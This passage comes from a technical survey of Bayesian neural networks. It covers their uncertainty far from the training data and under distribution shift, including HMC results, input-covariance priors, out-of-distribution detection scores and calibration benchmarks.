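One of their proposals is a check that needs no outputs from regions far from the training data. It samples inputs at which the BNN is confident and compares them with the training inputs. If many of the samples look nothing like the training data, the BNN is confident about unfamiliar inputs. A BNN with the periodic prior would fail this check even where its confidence is right, so the check only identifies regions where the confidence comes from the prior, and someone still has to decide whether the prior is believable there.

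### Accurate inference on photographs

D'Angelo and Henning could use exact or nearly exact inference because their problems were small. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* came as close as anyone had to exact inference on a modern image classifier. It ran HMC on a 20-layer network with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 512 specialised processors. It ran three chains, discarding 50 samples from each and keeping 240. Every sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a pass through all 40,960 training images, so the whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

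The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs and on corrupted versions, averaged over 16 types of corruption and five levels of severity.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 points |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
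| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |

HMC was the most accurate of these methods on ordinary photographs, six percentage points better than a single trained network. On corrupted photographs it lost that advantage, and every other approximation to the posterior did better. At the highest severity of one corruption, which makes the picture blocky, HMC was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

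Less accurate predictions might be acceptable if the classifier were also less confident in them. The probability that HMC was less confident about a random unfamiliar picture than about a random familiar one was 0.86 when the unfamiliar pictures were photographs of other classes and 0.88 when they were house numbers. Both values are slightly above the ensemble's, but a specialised detector reached 0.99 on house numbers. So HMC's confidence falls on unfamiliar pictures, but less reliably than one might expect from near-exact inference.

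HMC may not have fully sampled the posterior. The standard convergence check, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, was satisfactory for 91% of the predicted probabilities on ordinary photographs, but some weights clearly had not converged. HMC is a less precise reference on corrupted photographs. One chain and the other two combined predicted the same class for 94% of the ordinary photographs but only 86% of the corrupted ones. Incomplete sampling could therefore explain part of the loss, but there is also an explanation that would apply even to a perfect sampler.

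### Inputs that never vary in training

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is zero. The network multiplies the weight of such a pixel by zero for every training image, so the weight doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, this weight's posterior distribution is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead sets it to zero, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

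A linear model with two inputs shows the consequences:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad w_1, w_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.04).$$

Suppose $x_2$ is zero throughout the training data, and the data determine $w_1$ almost exactly. The predictive distribution at a new input then has mean $w_1 x_1$ and variance $0.04 + x_2^2$. At a new input with $x_2 = 3$, the standard deviation is 3.0, up from 0.2 when $x_2$ is zero. Ordinary training gives the same mean but keeps the standard deviation at 0.2. Which prediction is better depends on whether $x_2$ affects the output, and the training data contain no information about that.

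| True value of $w_2$ | Expected NLL at $x_2 = 3$, ordinary training | Expected NLL at $x_2 = 3$, exact Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 253 | 3.1 |

In the linear model, the BNN therefore behaves as one would hope. It loses about two nats if the new input is irrelevant, but avoids a much larger loss if the input matters. The mean prediction does not change, because the unknown weight is as likely to be positive as negative. An appendix by Izmailov and colleagues proves this for Bayesian linear regression in general.

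The problem is worse in nonlinear networks because the random contributions no longer cancel. Take one ReLU unit whose input is $2 + w_2 x_2$, again with $w_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Its average output is 2 when $x_2$ is 0, 2.45 when $x_2$ is 3, and 13 when $x_2$ is 30. The mean prediction therefore depends on an input the network has learned nothing about. In an image classifier, a large enough value of such an input can outweigh the rest of the image, so each sampled network picks a class according to its random weights. One corner pixel will rarely do this, but if noise with a standard deviation of 1 reaches 100 such pixels, and each weight has a prior variance of 0.01, the disturbance at every hidden unit has a standard deviation of 1.

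Inputs that stay at zero are one case of a more general problem. Whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. For example, suppose that standardised height and weight were always equal in training. In a linear model, the data then determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but don't constrain the difference $w_1 - w_2$. If the very tall, very light person from earlier is two standard deviations above the mean in height and two below it in weight, the output is $2(w_1 - w_2)$, which has a standard deviation of 2.8 under the prior above. Ordinary training makes $w_1$ and $w_2$ equal and predicts exactly zero.

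Very small data sets leave many weight directions unconstrained. Fifty images of digits can constrain each hidden unit's weights in at most 50 of 785 directions (784 pixels and a constant). With 50 training images, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC reached 53% accuracy and ordinary training reached 66%. With 1,000 images, both reached 90%.

They tested the explanation directly by adding noise to MNIST images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least harmed HMC but hardly affected ordinary training. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. For convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, the relevant directions are those in which the patches do not vary.

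This also explains why cruder methods get better results. With a weight penalty, every member of an ensemble sets the unused weights close to zero. The main defect of mean-field inference partly protects it. In the example with height and weight, it can keep $w_1 + w_2$ fixed only by making the distributions of both $w_1$ and $w_2$ narrow, which makes the distribution of their difference narrow too. The table gives accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST.

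| Method | Ordinary digits | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% |

This protection can make the ensemble underestimate its uncertainty. If every member sets the weight of a corner pixel to zero, changing that pixel cannot increase the disagreement between their predictions. The ensemble remains accurate if the pixel is irrelevant, but if the pixel matters, the predictions can be wrong without any rise in uncertainty.

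Izmailov and colleagues argue that many corrupted images are still easy to recognise, so a BNN should not be highly uncertain about a slightly noisy digit just because it differs from the training data. I.i.d. Gaussian priors lead to this uncertainty because they make a corner pixel as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit, which hardly anyone believes. The fault is therefore in the prior, since Bayes' rule was applied correctly.

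### A prior that discounts unused directions

Their proposed remedy is a prior for the first layer that follows the training inputs. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs after shifting them to mean zero. The weights into each hidden unit get the prior

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction in which the training inputs vary a lot, the prior variance is large. In a direction in which they do not vary at all, it is only $\epsilon$. The prior uses the training inputs but not their outputs.

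For a convolutional network on MNIST, the covariance prior raised HMC's accuracy from 33% to 58% under Gaussian noise and from 91% to 96% under noise that changes scattered pixels. It hardly helped with brightness and fog, which shift the average value of the whole picture. Another prior, designed for such shifts, keeps the sum of the weights in each filter small. On CIFAR-10, the covariance prior brought HMC roughly level with ensembles, although ordinary training was still better when the contrast changed. In a test with pixels that revealed the class only during training, the covariance prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Those pixels varied strongly in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

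In the linear model, the new prior with $\epsilon = 0.0001$ gives an expected NLL at $x_2 = 3$ of −0.2 if $w_2$ is 0 and 247 if $w_2$ is 1.5, nearly the same as with ordinary training. The prior prevents the harmful noise by assuming that directions without variation in training do not matter. This assumption is sensible for the corners of a picture, but it would be dangerous for a sensor that read zero throughout testing because the fault it detects never occurred.

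### The dispute over vague priors

In 2020 Gelada and Buckman argued that there was no reason to expect useful uncertainty from independent Gaussian priors on millions of weights. Large networks can fit training data even if the labels are random, so the networks that fit the correct labels must include some that give sensible answers elsewhere and others that give arbitrary ones. The likelihood cannot separate these networks, so only the prior determines how much weight each gets. If the modeller chose a vague prior without regard to how networks generalise, Gelada and Buckman see no grounds for trusting either the average of the networks' predictions or the disagreement between them.

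Wilson and Izmailov replied in the same year that a prior can be vague about weights without being vague about functions. The architecture turns random weights into highly structured functions, and they argue that this structure favours functions that generalise. They also distinguish between which functions a prior allows and how much probability it gives them. A Gaussian process can fit random labels too, yet it generalises well because it assigns them much lower probability than regular ones. Suppose the prior gives a total probability of $10^{-6}$ to functions that fit the data and generalise, and $10^{-12}$ to functions that fit the data and are arbitrary elsewhere. The posterior then favours the first group by a million to one, even though both groups were improbable under the prior.

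Near the data, the evidence supports Wilson and Izmailov. If most of the posterior probability were on networks that generalise badly, HMC would not have reached 89.6% accuracy on new photographs. The same study, which they co-wrote, found good results over a wide range of prior variances. On film reviews, three families of priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. The study concluded that the architecture matters more than the details of the weight prior.

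But those comparisons of priors used ordinary test data. One possible explanation in the study for the small effect of the prior's scale is that larger weights make each network more confident, but probabilities cannot rise above 1, so beyond some point nothing changes. Regression outputs have no such limit. Doubling the standard deviation of the output weights doubles the prior spread of their contribution, and far from the data most of that spread can remain after training. This is consistent with the large differences D'Angelo and Henning saw between two priors that fitted the same data.

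The undetermined weights are also exactly the case that worried Gelada and Buckman. Along those directions in weight space, the posterior equals the vague prior, and the architecture did not prevent the random weights from ruining the predictions. The two HMC studies therefore support each side, but on different inputs. Network priors favour good functions where new inputs resemble the old ones, but they are not guaranteed to do so in directions that the training data do not constrain.

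### Matching the prior to a Gaussian process

If the usual priors are unreliable far from the data, we can try to specify directly how functions should behave there. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran and colleagues start with a Gaussian process that expresses the desired behaviour. They draw functions from it and from the BNN's prior, evaluate them at a finite set of inputs, and adjust the prior on the weights until the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of function values is small. They then run ordinary inference with the adjusted prior.

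This assumes that functions far from the data vary as the chosen kernel describes. With a Gaussian-shaped kernel, the epistemic standard deviation far from the data returns to the kernel's prior value, so the user has in effect chosen the width of the intervals there in advance. Estimating that value from the training data helps only if the function varies as much elsewhere as it does near the data.

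D'Angelo and Henning point out that all such methods guarantee the desired behaviour only on a set of inputs that someone has to choose. They show this with a related method, which uses a formula to build a weight prior from a Gaussian process. They apply it to a network of 3,000 units and match the process only within a limited range. Within that range the user can express real knowledge, but covering every unfamiliar input in advance is hard, and they compare it to training on examples of unfamiliar data. The range from −10 to 10 is easy to cover for a single input, but no practical number of points comes close to covering the possible inputs when there are 784 pixels.

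Tran and colleagues mainly reported errors and likelihoods on standard regression and image benchmarks. These results provide little evidence about regions that neither the training inputs nor the matching inputs cover.

### Making uncertainty depend on distance

The architecture can also provide a suitable kernel. D'Angelo and Henning used networks with cosine activations, whose kernel in the infinite-width limit depends almost entirely on the distance between two inputs. With the same settings as in the ReLU example, the network's prior variance stays between 2.00 and 2.14 everywhere. In their plots, the cosine network's uncertainty was low at the two clusters and high everywhere else, closely resembling that of a Gaussian process with a Gaussian-shaped kernel.

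They also tried radial basis units, which worked near the data, but the uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plot. The prior centres the units around the origin, so few of them respond far from it, and the prior variance falls off as $\exp(-\|x\|^2/\sigma_m^2)$, apart from a constant for the bias. At a distance of $2\sigma_m$ from the origin, less than 2% of the varying part is left. Even with exact inference, such a network therefore becomes more certain farther from the origin.

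For larger networks, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed SNGP, which replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process and limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances. They measured accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs on image and language tasks, where SNGP was competitive with ensembles. None of these scores measures the width of regression intervals.

All of these methods assume that distance from the data is a good guide to ignorance in every direction. The covariance prior of Izmailov and colleagues is based on the opposite assumption for a corner pixel, and the training data are equally consistent with both. A Gaussian-shaped kernel returns to its full prior variance if that pixel changes enough, while the covariance prior makes the change irrelevant.

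Distance is also hard to interpret when there are many inputs. If 784 inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two typical points from the same distribution are about 40 apart. With a kernel length scale of 1, every test point would count as completely unfamiliar, so the user has to choose a much larger scale. D'Angelo and Henning warn that the analogy with density estimation is likely to fail in high dimensions.

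### Training on invented data

Hafner and colleagues proposed noise contrastive priors in 2018. Their method adds random noise to each training input and trains the network to give a wide distribution of outputs for the noisy input. It assumes that these noisy inputs represent the region far from the training data. The user chooses both the size of the noise and the width of the output distribution.

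Suppose the data have a single input, with a gap between −2 and 2, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The middle of the gap is four standard deviations from the nearest data, so almost no noisy copies reach it. The BNN's behavior there depends on how the network extends the high uncertainty from the edges of the gap. More noise would fill the gap, but it would also put more copies on familiar inputs on the other side.

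Hafner and colleagues tested the method in active learning and on a large data set of flight delays. Active learning tests whether the uncertainties rank inputs correctly, but not whether the uncertainties are the right size.

A more recent proposal puts the prior on the data instead of the weights. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, treats the distribution that produces inputs and outputs as the unknown. The prior on it is a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The user supplies a guess $F_0$ at the data distribution and a number $\alpha$ that says how many observations the guess is worth. After $n$ real observations, the expected distribution is

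$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha}\, F_n + \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}\, F_0,$$

where $F_n$ gives equal weight to each observation. To draw one network, the method invents some data points from $F_0$, assigns random weights to the real and invented points, and trains a network on the weighted mixture. Repeating this with new points and weights gives a collection of networks. With $\alpha = 10$ and 200 observations, the invented points have about 5% of the total weight. They hardly affect the fit where real data are plentiful, but in an empty region they are all the network has to go on.

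Vashishtha tested this on a ring of training points in two dimensions. The invented inputs were spread evenly over a square that included the ring and the hole inside it, and the invented outputs came from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The table gives the mutual information between output and network, averaged over each region, in nats.

| Method | In the hole | On the ring |
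|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-process prior | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The new method shows the strongest contrast in uncertainty between the hole and the ring, and mean-field inference shows none, as expected from the theorems about its variance. But the invented points covered the hole by design. About six of the 50 given to each network would have landed there, each with a random output. The high uncertainty in the hole therefore confirms that the method carries out its assumption.

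The contrast also doesn't show whether the uncertainty is the right size. For roughly Gaussian predictions, the mutual information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + s^2/\sigma^2)$, where $s$ is the epistemic standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the noise standard deviation, here 0.3. The new method's 1.41 nats therefore corresponds to an epistemic standard deviation of about 1.2, and the ordinary ensemble's 0.29 nats to about 0.27. If the formula for the ring continues inwards, the function stays between −1 and 1 in the hole, with a typical distance from zero of 0.7. Around a mean near zero, a spread of 1.2 would be too wide for this function and 0.27 would be too narrow. Different invented outputs would have directly changed the 1.41 nats.

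Vashishtha's main application is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In one test, the program earns a reward only after 20 correct moves in a row. With the new method, it learned to do this reliably after about 600 attempts, compared with 5,200 for an ensemble with prior functions. Without invented data, it failed in all ten runs. The invented experiences in this test had rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, while each real step towards the goal carried a penalty of 0.0005. The invented data therefore favoured higher predicted rewards in situations the program had not yet encountered. This optimism is useful for exploration, where a wrong guess uses up one more attempt, but it would be a poor basis for a prediction interval.

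## Image classifiers and language models, where far-away inputs may have no correct label

In regression, one could in principle measure the output at any input and score the prediction against it. But when a classifier of the ten digits receives a picture of a shoe, no class is correct, so one can't compute the NLL.

One could invent a label for the shoe, but the score would depend on the label chosen. Suppose a network gives the digit 8 a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. Its NLL is 0.01 if the shoe is labeled an 8, and 6.8 if it is labeled any other digit. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has an NLL of 2.3 whatever the label. Averaged over all ten labels, the even prediction scores best, but only because we chose to weight the labels equally. Calibration has a similar problem. If every answer counts as wrong, the classifier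 should have no confidence in any digit, but its probabilities must add up to 1, so the highest can't be below 0.1.

Researchers therefore usually settle for a weaker test. They compute one uncertainty score per input and check whether it tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

### Entropy and mutual information

The two usual scores come from the earlier decomposition of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The first is the total entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information $I$ between the label and the weights, which equals $H$ minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The table gives three cases, each with three networks and three classes.

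| Case | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | $H$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doubt | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Shared confidence | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |

The average prediction, and therefore its entropy, can be the same whether each sampled network is unsure or the networks confidently disagree. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should make each network unsure, while an image of a shoe should ideally make the networks disagree. But the networks can also all confidently give the shoe the same label, and then both the entropy and the measure of disagreement are low.

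Neither score can exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, and mutual information also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of networks. Mutual information for an ensemble of five networks is therefore at most 1.61 nats, so comparing it with the value from a method that draws hundreds of networks can be misleading.

### What AUROC measures

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises how well a score $s$ separates the two groups. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs above a threshold against the share of familiar inputs above it, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input $x'$ has a higher score than a random familiar input $x$, with ties counting half:

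$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x') > s(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(x') = s(x)\big).$$

Suppose four digits have mutual information 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and four shoes have 0.04, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60. The shoe has the higher mutual information in 13 of the 16 digit-shoe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all eight by 100 would not change it. This means AUROC does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. A classifier that was 99.9% confident about every digit and 99% confident about every shoe would have a perfect AUROC, even though it was almost certain that each shoe was a digit.

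A related measure, FPR95, is the share of one group misclassified when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. Papers differ in which group they use for the 95%, so FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable.

AUROC also depends on which out-of-distribution images are used. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained digit classifiers on small samples of MNIST and tested them on pictures of clothing, characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), Japanese characters, and letters in various fonts. They compared an ordinary network with a mean-field BNN of the same architecture, sampling 500 networks from the BNN. The table gives the AUROC.

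| Training images | Network and score | Clothing | Omniglot | Japanese | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Ordinary, entropy | 0.524 | 0.145 | 0.662 | 0.542 |
| 500 | BNN, entropy | 0.831 | 0.991 | 0.753 | 0.857 |
| 500 | BNN, mutual information | 0.816 | 0.939 | 0.861 | 0.852 |
| 5,000 | Ordinary, entropy | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| 5,000 | BNN, entropy | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
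| 5,000 | BNN, mutual information | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.929 |

With 500 training images, the ordinary network was usually more certain about an Omniglot character than about a digit, but its uncertainty distinguished Japanese characters from digits somewhat better than chance. Testing it on only one of these sets would have been misleading about the other.

The BNN is clearly better in this experiment. With 500 images, this may be partly because it was also more accurate on digits, at 92.6% against 84.2%. With 5,000 images the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, and the BNN kept most of its advantage, so accuracy doesn't explain all of it. The ordinary network's result on Omniglot is erratic, going from 0.145 with 500 images to 0.858 with 1,000 and 0.717 with 5,000, which suggests that chance in training has a large effect.

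The advantage almost disappeared on photographs. Raina and Schmah adapted an ImageNet-trained network to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, once as an ordinary network and once as a BNN. Averaged over four out-of-distribution datasets, entropy had an AUROC of 0.905 for the ordinary network and 0.912 for the BNN, while the BNN's mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.687. They attribute this failure to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight, whereas the digit experiments used a mixture of two Gaussians. The prior may be the cause, but the architecture, the images and the pretraining on ImageNet also differed from the digit experiments. Isolating the prior's effect would require training the same network with each prior.

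Raina and Schmah got the best result on the photographs with a simpler score than either of these. They averaged each class's raw score over the sampled networks and used the largest average, which gave an AUROC of 0.926, but a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign pictures would also have flagged 28% of the familiar ones.

### Training with examples of unfamiliar inputs

If a BNN isn't uncertain enough about images unlike those it is trained to classify, one can add some to its training. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspected that BNNs detected such images less well than the best non-Bayesian methods only because those methods already used some in training. The standard one, outlier exposure, adds a term to the training objective that rewards equal class probabilities on a set of outliers.

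They tried four ways of including outliers in the likelihood. The simplest adds a "none of these" class and gives every outlier that label. The shoe then has a correct label, and therefore an NLL. The second keeps the original classes but treats "equal probability for every class" as the observed label. The third uses such labels only for the outliers, and the fourth turns outlier exposure into a likelihood.

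The outliers were small versions of ImageNet photographs, and the tests used six other foreign datasets. The table gives the FPR95 in percent, and lower is better. "With outliers" means outlier exposure for the ordinary network and the extra class for the other three.

| Method | CIFAR-10, without outliers | CIFAR-10, with outliers | CIFAR-100, without outliers | CIFAR-100, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
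| Ordinary network | 52.4 | 22.8 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Laplace | 53.6 | 20.1 | 81.3 | 47.4 |
| Mean-field, last layer only | 36.5 | 28.0 | 77.6 | 49.9 |
| Ensemble | 32.3 | 17.0 | 73.3 | 44.4 |

The outliers made far more difference than the choice of inference method. Without them, Laplace was no better than ordinary training. In the fairest comparison, outlier exposure on an ordinary network scored 22.8 on CIFAR-10 and 54.0 on CIFAR-100, while the same objective with Laplace scored 23.3 and 53.9, so the Bayesian part added nothing to detection. It did reduce the calibration error on familiar pictures, from 15.0 to 4.4 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs.

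The outliers cover only some unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet photographs are a good sample of the pictures that might reach a photo classifier by mistake, but Kristiadi and colleagues concede that it is unclear where to find outliers for specialised problems such as medical analysis. They also repeated the training with artificial noise, made by scrambling and blurring the training pictures. The extra class still helped, though less, with an FPR95 of 26.4 on CIFAR-10 and 64.5 on CIFAR-100. But a bad choice of outliers can be much worse than none. For a classifier of house numbers, Laplace had an FPR95 of 17.1 without outliers. Adding outliers with equal-probability labels lowered this to 1.0 when they were photographs but raised it to 93.7 when they were noise.

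There is still an argument for combining training on outliers with a Gaussian over the last layer, because the outliers deal with foreign inputs near the data and the Gaussian gives some protection where there are no outliers. In a two-dimensional example, Kristiadi and colleagues drew outliers from a square around the data. Beyond the square, the ordinary network became overconfident again. The Laplace version was less overconfident, as expected, because the Gaussian limits a ReLU classifier's confidence far from the data.

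### Does disagreement shrink in large networks?

Most of these experiments used small networks. Two studies from 2024 found that mutual information gets smaller as networks grow, which would be a serious problem if it meant that large models can't signal unfamiliar inputs.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks, and also trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout. They varied the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images. They expected mutual information to fall with more data and to rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. On digits, mutual information instead fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it dipped for large networks with little data, where they had expected a peak. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs was below 0.5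 for those networks and for small networks with a lot of data. Detection worked well for large networks with a lot of data.

Fellaji and Pennerath's expectation about size is too strong. With suitably scaled priors, a BNN approaches a fixed Gaussian process as its layers widen, so its exact uncertainty should level off. It still shouldn't vanish far from the data, and if the measured disagreement does, the approximation is the cause. For small data sets, the cause may simply be too little training. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, 200 on CIFAR-10, so with the same batch size a network with 100 images received about a hundredth as many updates as one with 10,000. Networks that have hardly moved from their starting weights may all assign nearly equal probabilities to every class, and then they can't disagree much.

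Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes a different explanation, which starts from a fact about averages. Suppose one puts networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and then measures the disagreement between the groups. At the far input in the four-network regression example, single networks had a variance of 6.5. The averages of groups of 16 independent networks would have a variance of only 0.4. Mutual information behaves similarly, because

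$$I(y;\, \text{network}) = I(y;\, \text{group}) + I(y;\, \text{network} \mid \text{group}).$$

Regrouping a given collection of networks changes neither the left-hand side nor the averaged prediction. With larger groups, more of the networks' disagreement falls within groups and less between them. Anyone who sees only the group averages will mistake the disagreement within groups for noise in the data.

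Kirsch confirmed this on a sine curve with four training points, using ten groups of 1 to 64 networks. The disagreement between groups disappeared as the groups grew, even where there was no data. He then divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of increasing size, and the AUROC on house numbers slowly fell. The second test is harder to interpret, because the number of groups fell from 24 to 2 at the same time, and two groups give a poor estimate of disagreement.

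It is disputed whether the argument about groups of networks extends to single wide ones. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. As evidence, he extracted ten sub-networks from one wide digit classifier by switching off different weights, and nearly recovered the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. But the procedure rewarded differences between the sub-networks, so some disagreement was bound to appear. The sub-networks' entropy was also worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's. Kirsch says the results are consistent with his explanation but do not prove it.

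He also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, he says, training leads to the same function from every random start. This holds only if the untrained networks' outputs are close to zero. Otherwise each trained network keeps part of its random starting function where there are no data, like the hat whose height training left unchanged, so the members of an ensemble still differ there.

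The shrinkage seems real, since both studies found it in wide digit classifiers, but its effect on detection is less clear. In Kirsch's digit experiments, mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks widened, yet the AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly. Shrinkage does the most harm when people rely on the size of the score, for example by choosing a threshold on a small network and keeping it for a larger one.

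### Whether detectors answer the right question

Even if networks are sampled from the exact posterior, their disagreement might fail to identify an image that belongs to none of the training classes. A classifier's likelihood is a product of terms $p(y_n \mid x_n, w)$, which take the inputs as given, so it doesn't describe which inputs are common. Training on trucks and cars therefore rewards a network for telling the two apart, but not for learning what separates both from dogs.

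Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty scores measure doubt about which known label fits, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. The scores can therefore be high for a familiar input that is ambiguous, and low for a foreign input that happens to have the features of one class. Mutual information can help with the ambiguous input, because it is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, however unsure they are. It can't help with the foreign input if all the networks rely on the same misleading features and are confident in the same label. Li and colleagues accordingly count Bayesian methods and ensembles among the remedies that don't solve the problem.

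Methods that measure distance between features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and distance to the training features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537. They also trained linear detectors on both familiar and foreign features from four ImageNet classifiers, and even these could not fully separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear detector could do better, and the distance they test is itself nonlinear.

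Another of their experiments is more convincing. They kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from one foreign set, which raised the AUROC of the distance method by more than ten percentage points on average. But with one of the classifiers, directions chosen for one foreign set worsened detection of the others. The earlier objection to training with outliers applies here too, because what is learned from one kind of foreign input may not carry over to another.

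The scores are still useful. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and an AUROC of 0.9 is much better than guessing. But a high AUROC on one foreign dataset shows only that uncertainty about the label tended to be higher for unfamiliar inputs in that test. Modelling the inputs directly is an alternative, but it can also fail, because some generative models give foreign images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

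### When the labels remain valid

A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label. For inputs like this, accuracy and NLL are well defined, and one can check whether the model's predicted probabilities are right. Li and colleagues use the standard terms "covariate shift" when the labels stay valid and "semantic shift" when the input belongs to a new class.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen class, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

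$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall into bin $b$. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, also report a signed version that leaves out the absolute value, so that a negative result means overconfidence. The bins then cancel, and the signed error is just the overall accuracy minus the average confidence. A classifier that is right about 70% of blurred photographs with an average confidence of 85% scores −0.15, however its confidence is distributed. Overconfidence on some inputs can therefore hide underconfidence on others, although in their experiments the signed and unsigned errors usually had about the same size.

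Modern comparisons of this kind began with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), which tested a few popular methods on shifted data. Deep ensembles did best and variational inference did worst. Seligmann and colleagues later tested newer methods on more realistic shifts, mostly from WILDS, a collection of data sets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in real applications. They started from pre-trained networks in all but one regression task. The table describes the five classification tasks. "Bayesian ensembles" are ensembles whose members are approximations such as SWAG or mean-field inference instead of single networks.

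| Task | Change at test time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 animal species | New camera locations | Ensembles more accurate and better calibrated; the Laplace ensemble underconfident |
| 62 uses of land and buildings | Other years | Ensembles better again; Laplace less accurate than the other methods |
| 1,139 treatments of cells | New laboratory batches | Ensembles better; most variational methods much less accurate |
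| Toxic or harmless comments | Worst result over groups mentioned | No gain from ensembles; mean-field inference among the most accurate |
| Star ratings of products | New reviewers | No gain in accuracy from ensembles; mean-field inference accurate but overconfident |

On the image tasks, the Bayesian ensembles were only slightly better than ordinary deep ensembles. Seligmann and colleagues observe that ensembling mainly lowers confidence. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, as they usually are under distribution shift, but worsens it if they were already well calibrated. On the regression task, which predicts wealth in Africa from satellite images, the deep ensemble reached a correlation of 0.52 with the true values, close to the 0.53 of the best specialised method. Differences in accuracy between the Bayesian methods on this task were within the noise.

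They suspect that ensembles failed on text because all members started from the same pre-trained network and ended in the same peak of the posterior. But on the image tasks, where ensembles worked, the members also shared a starting point except for their last layers. The number of updates was also similar, at 84,000 for the comments and 97,000 for the animals. The architecture remains a possible cause, and both text tasks used the same one.

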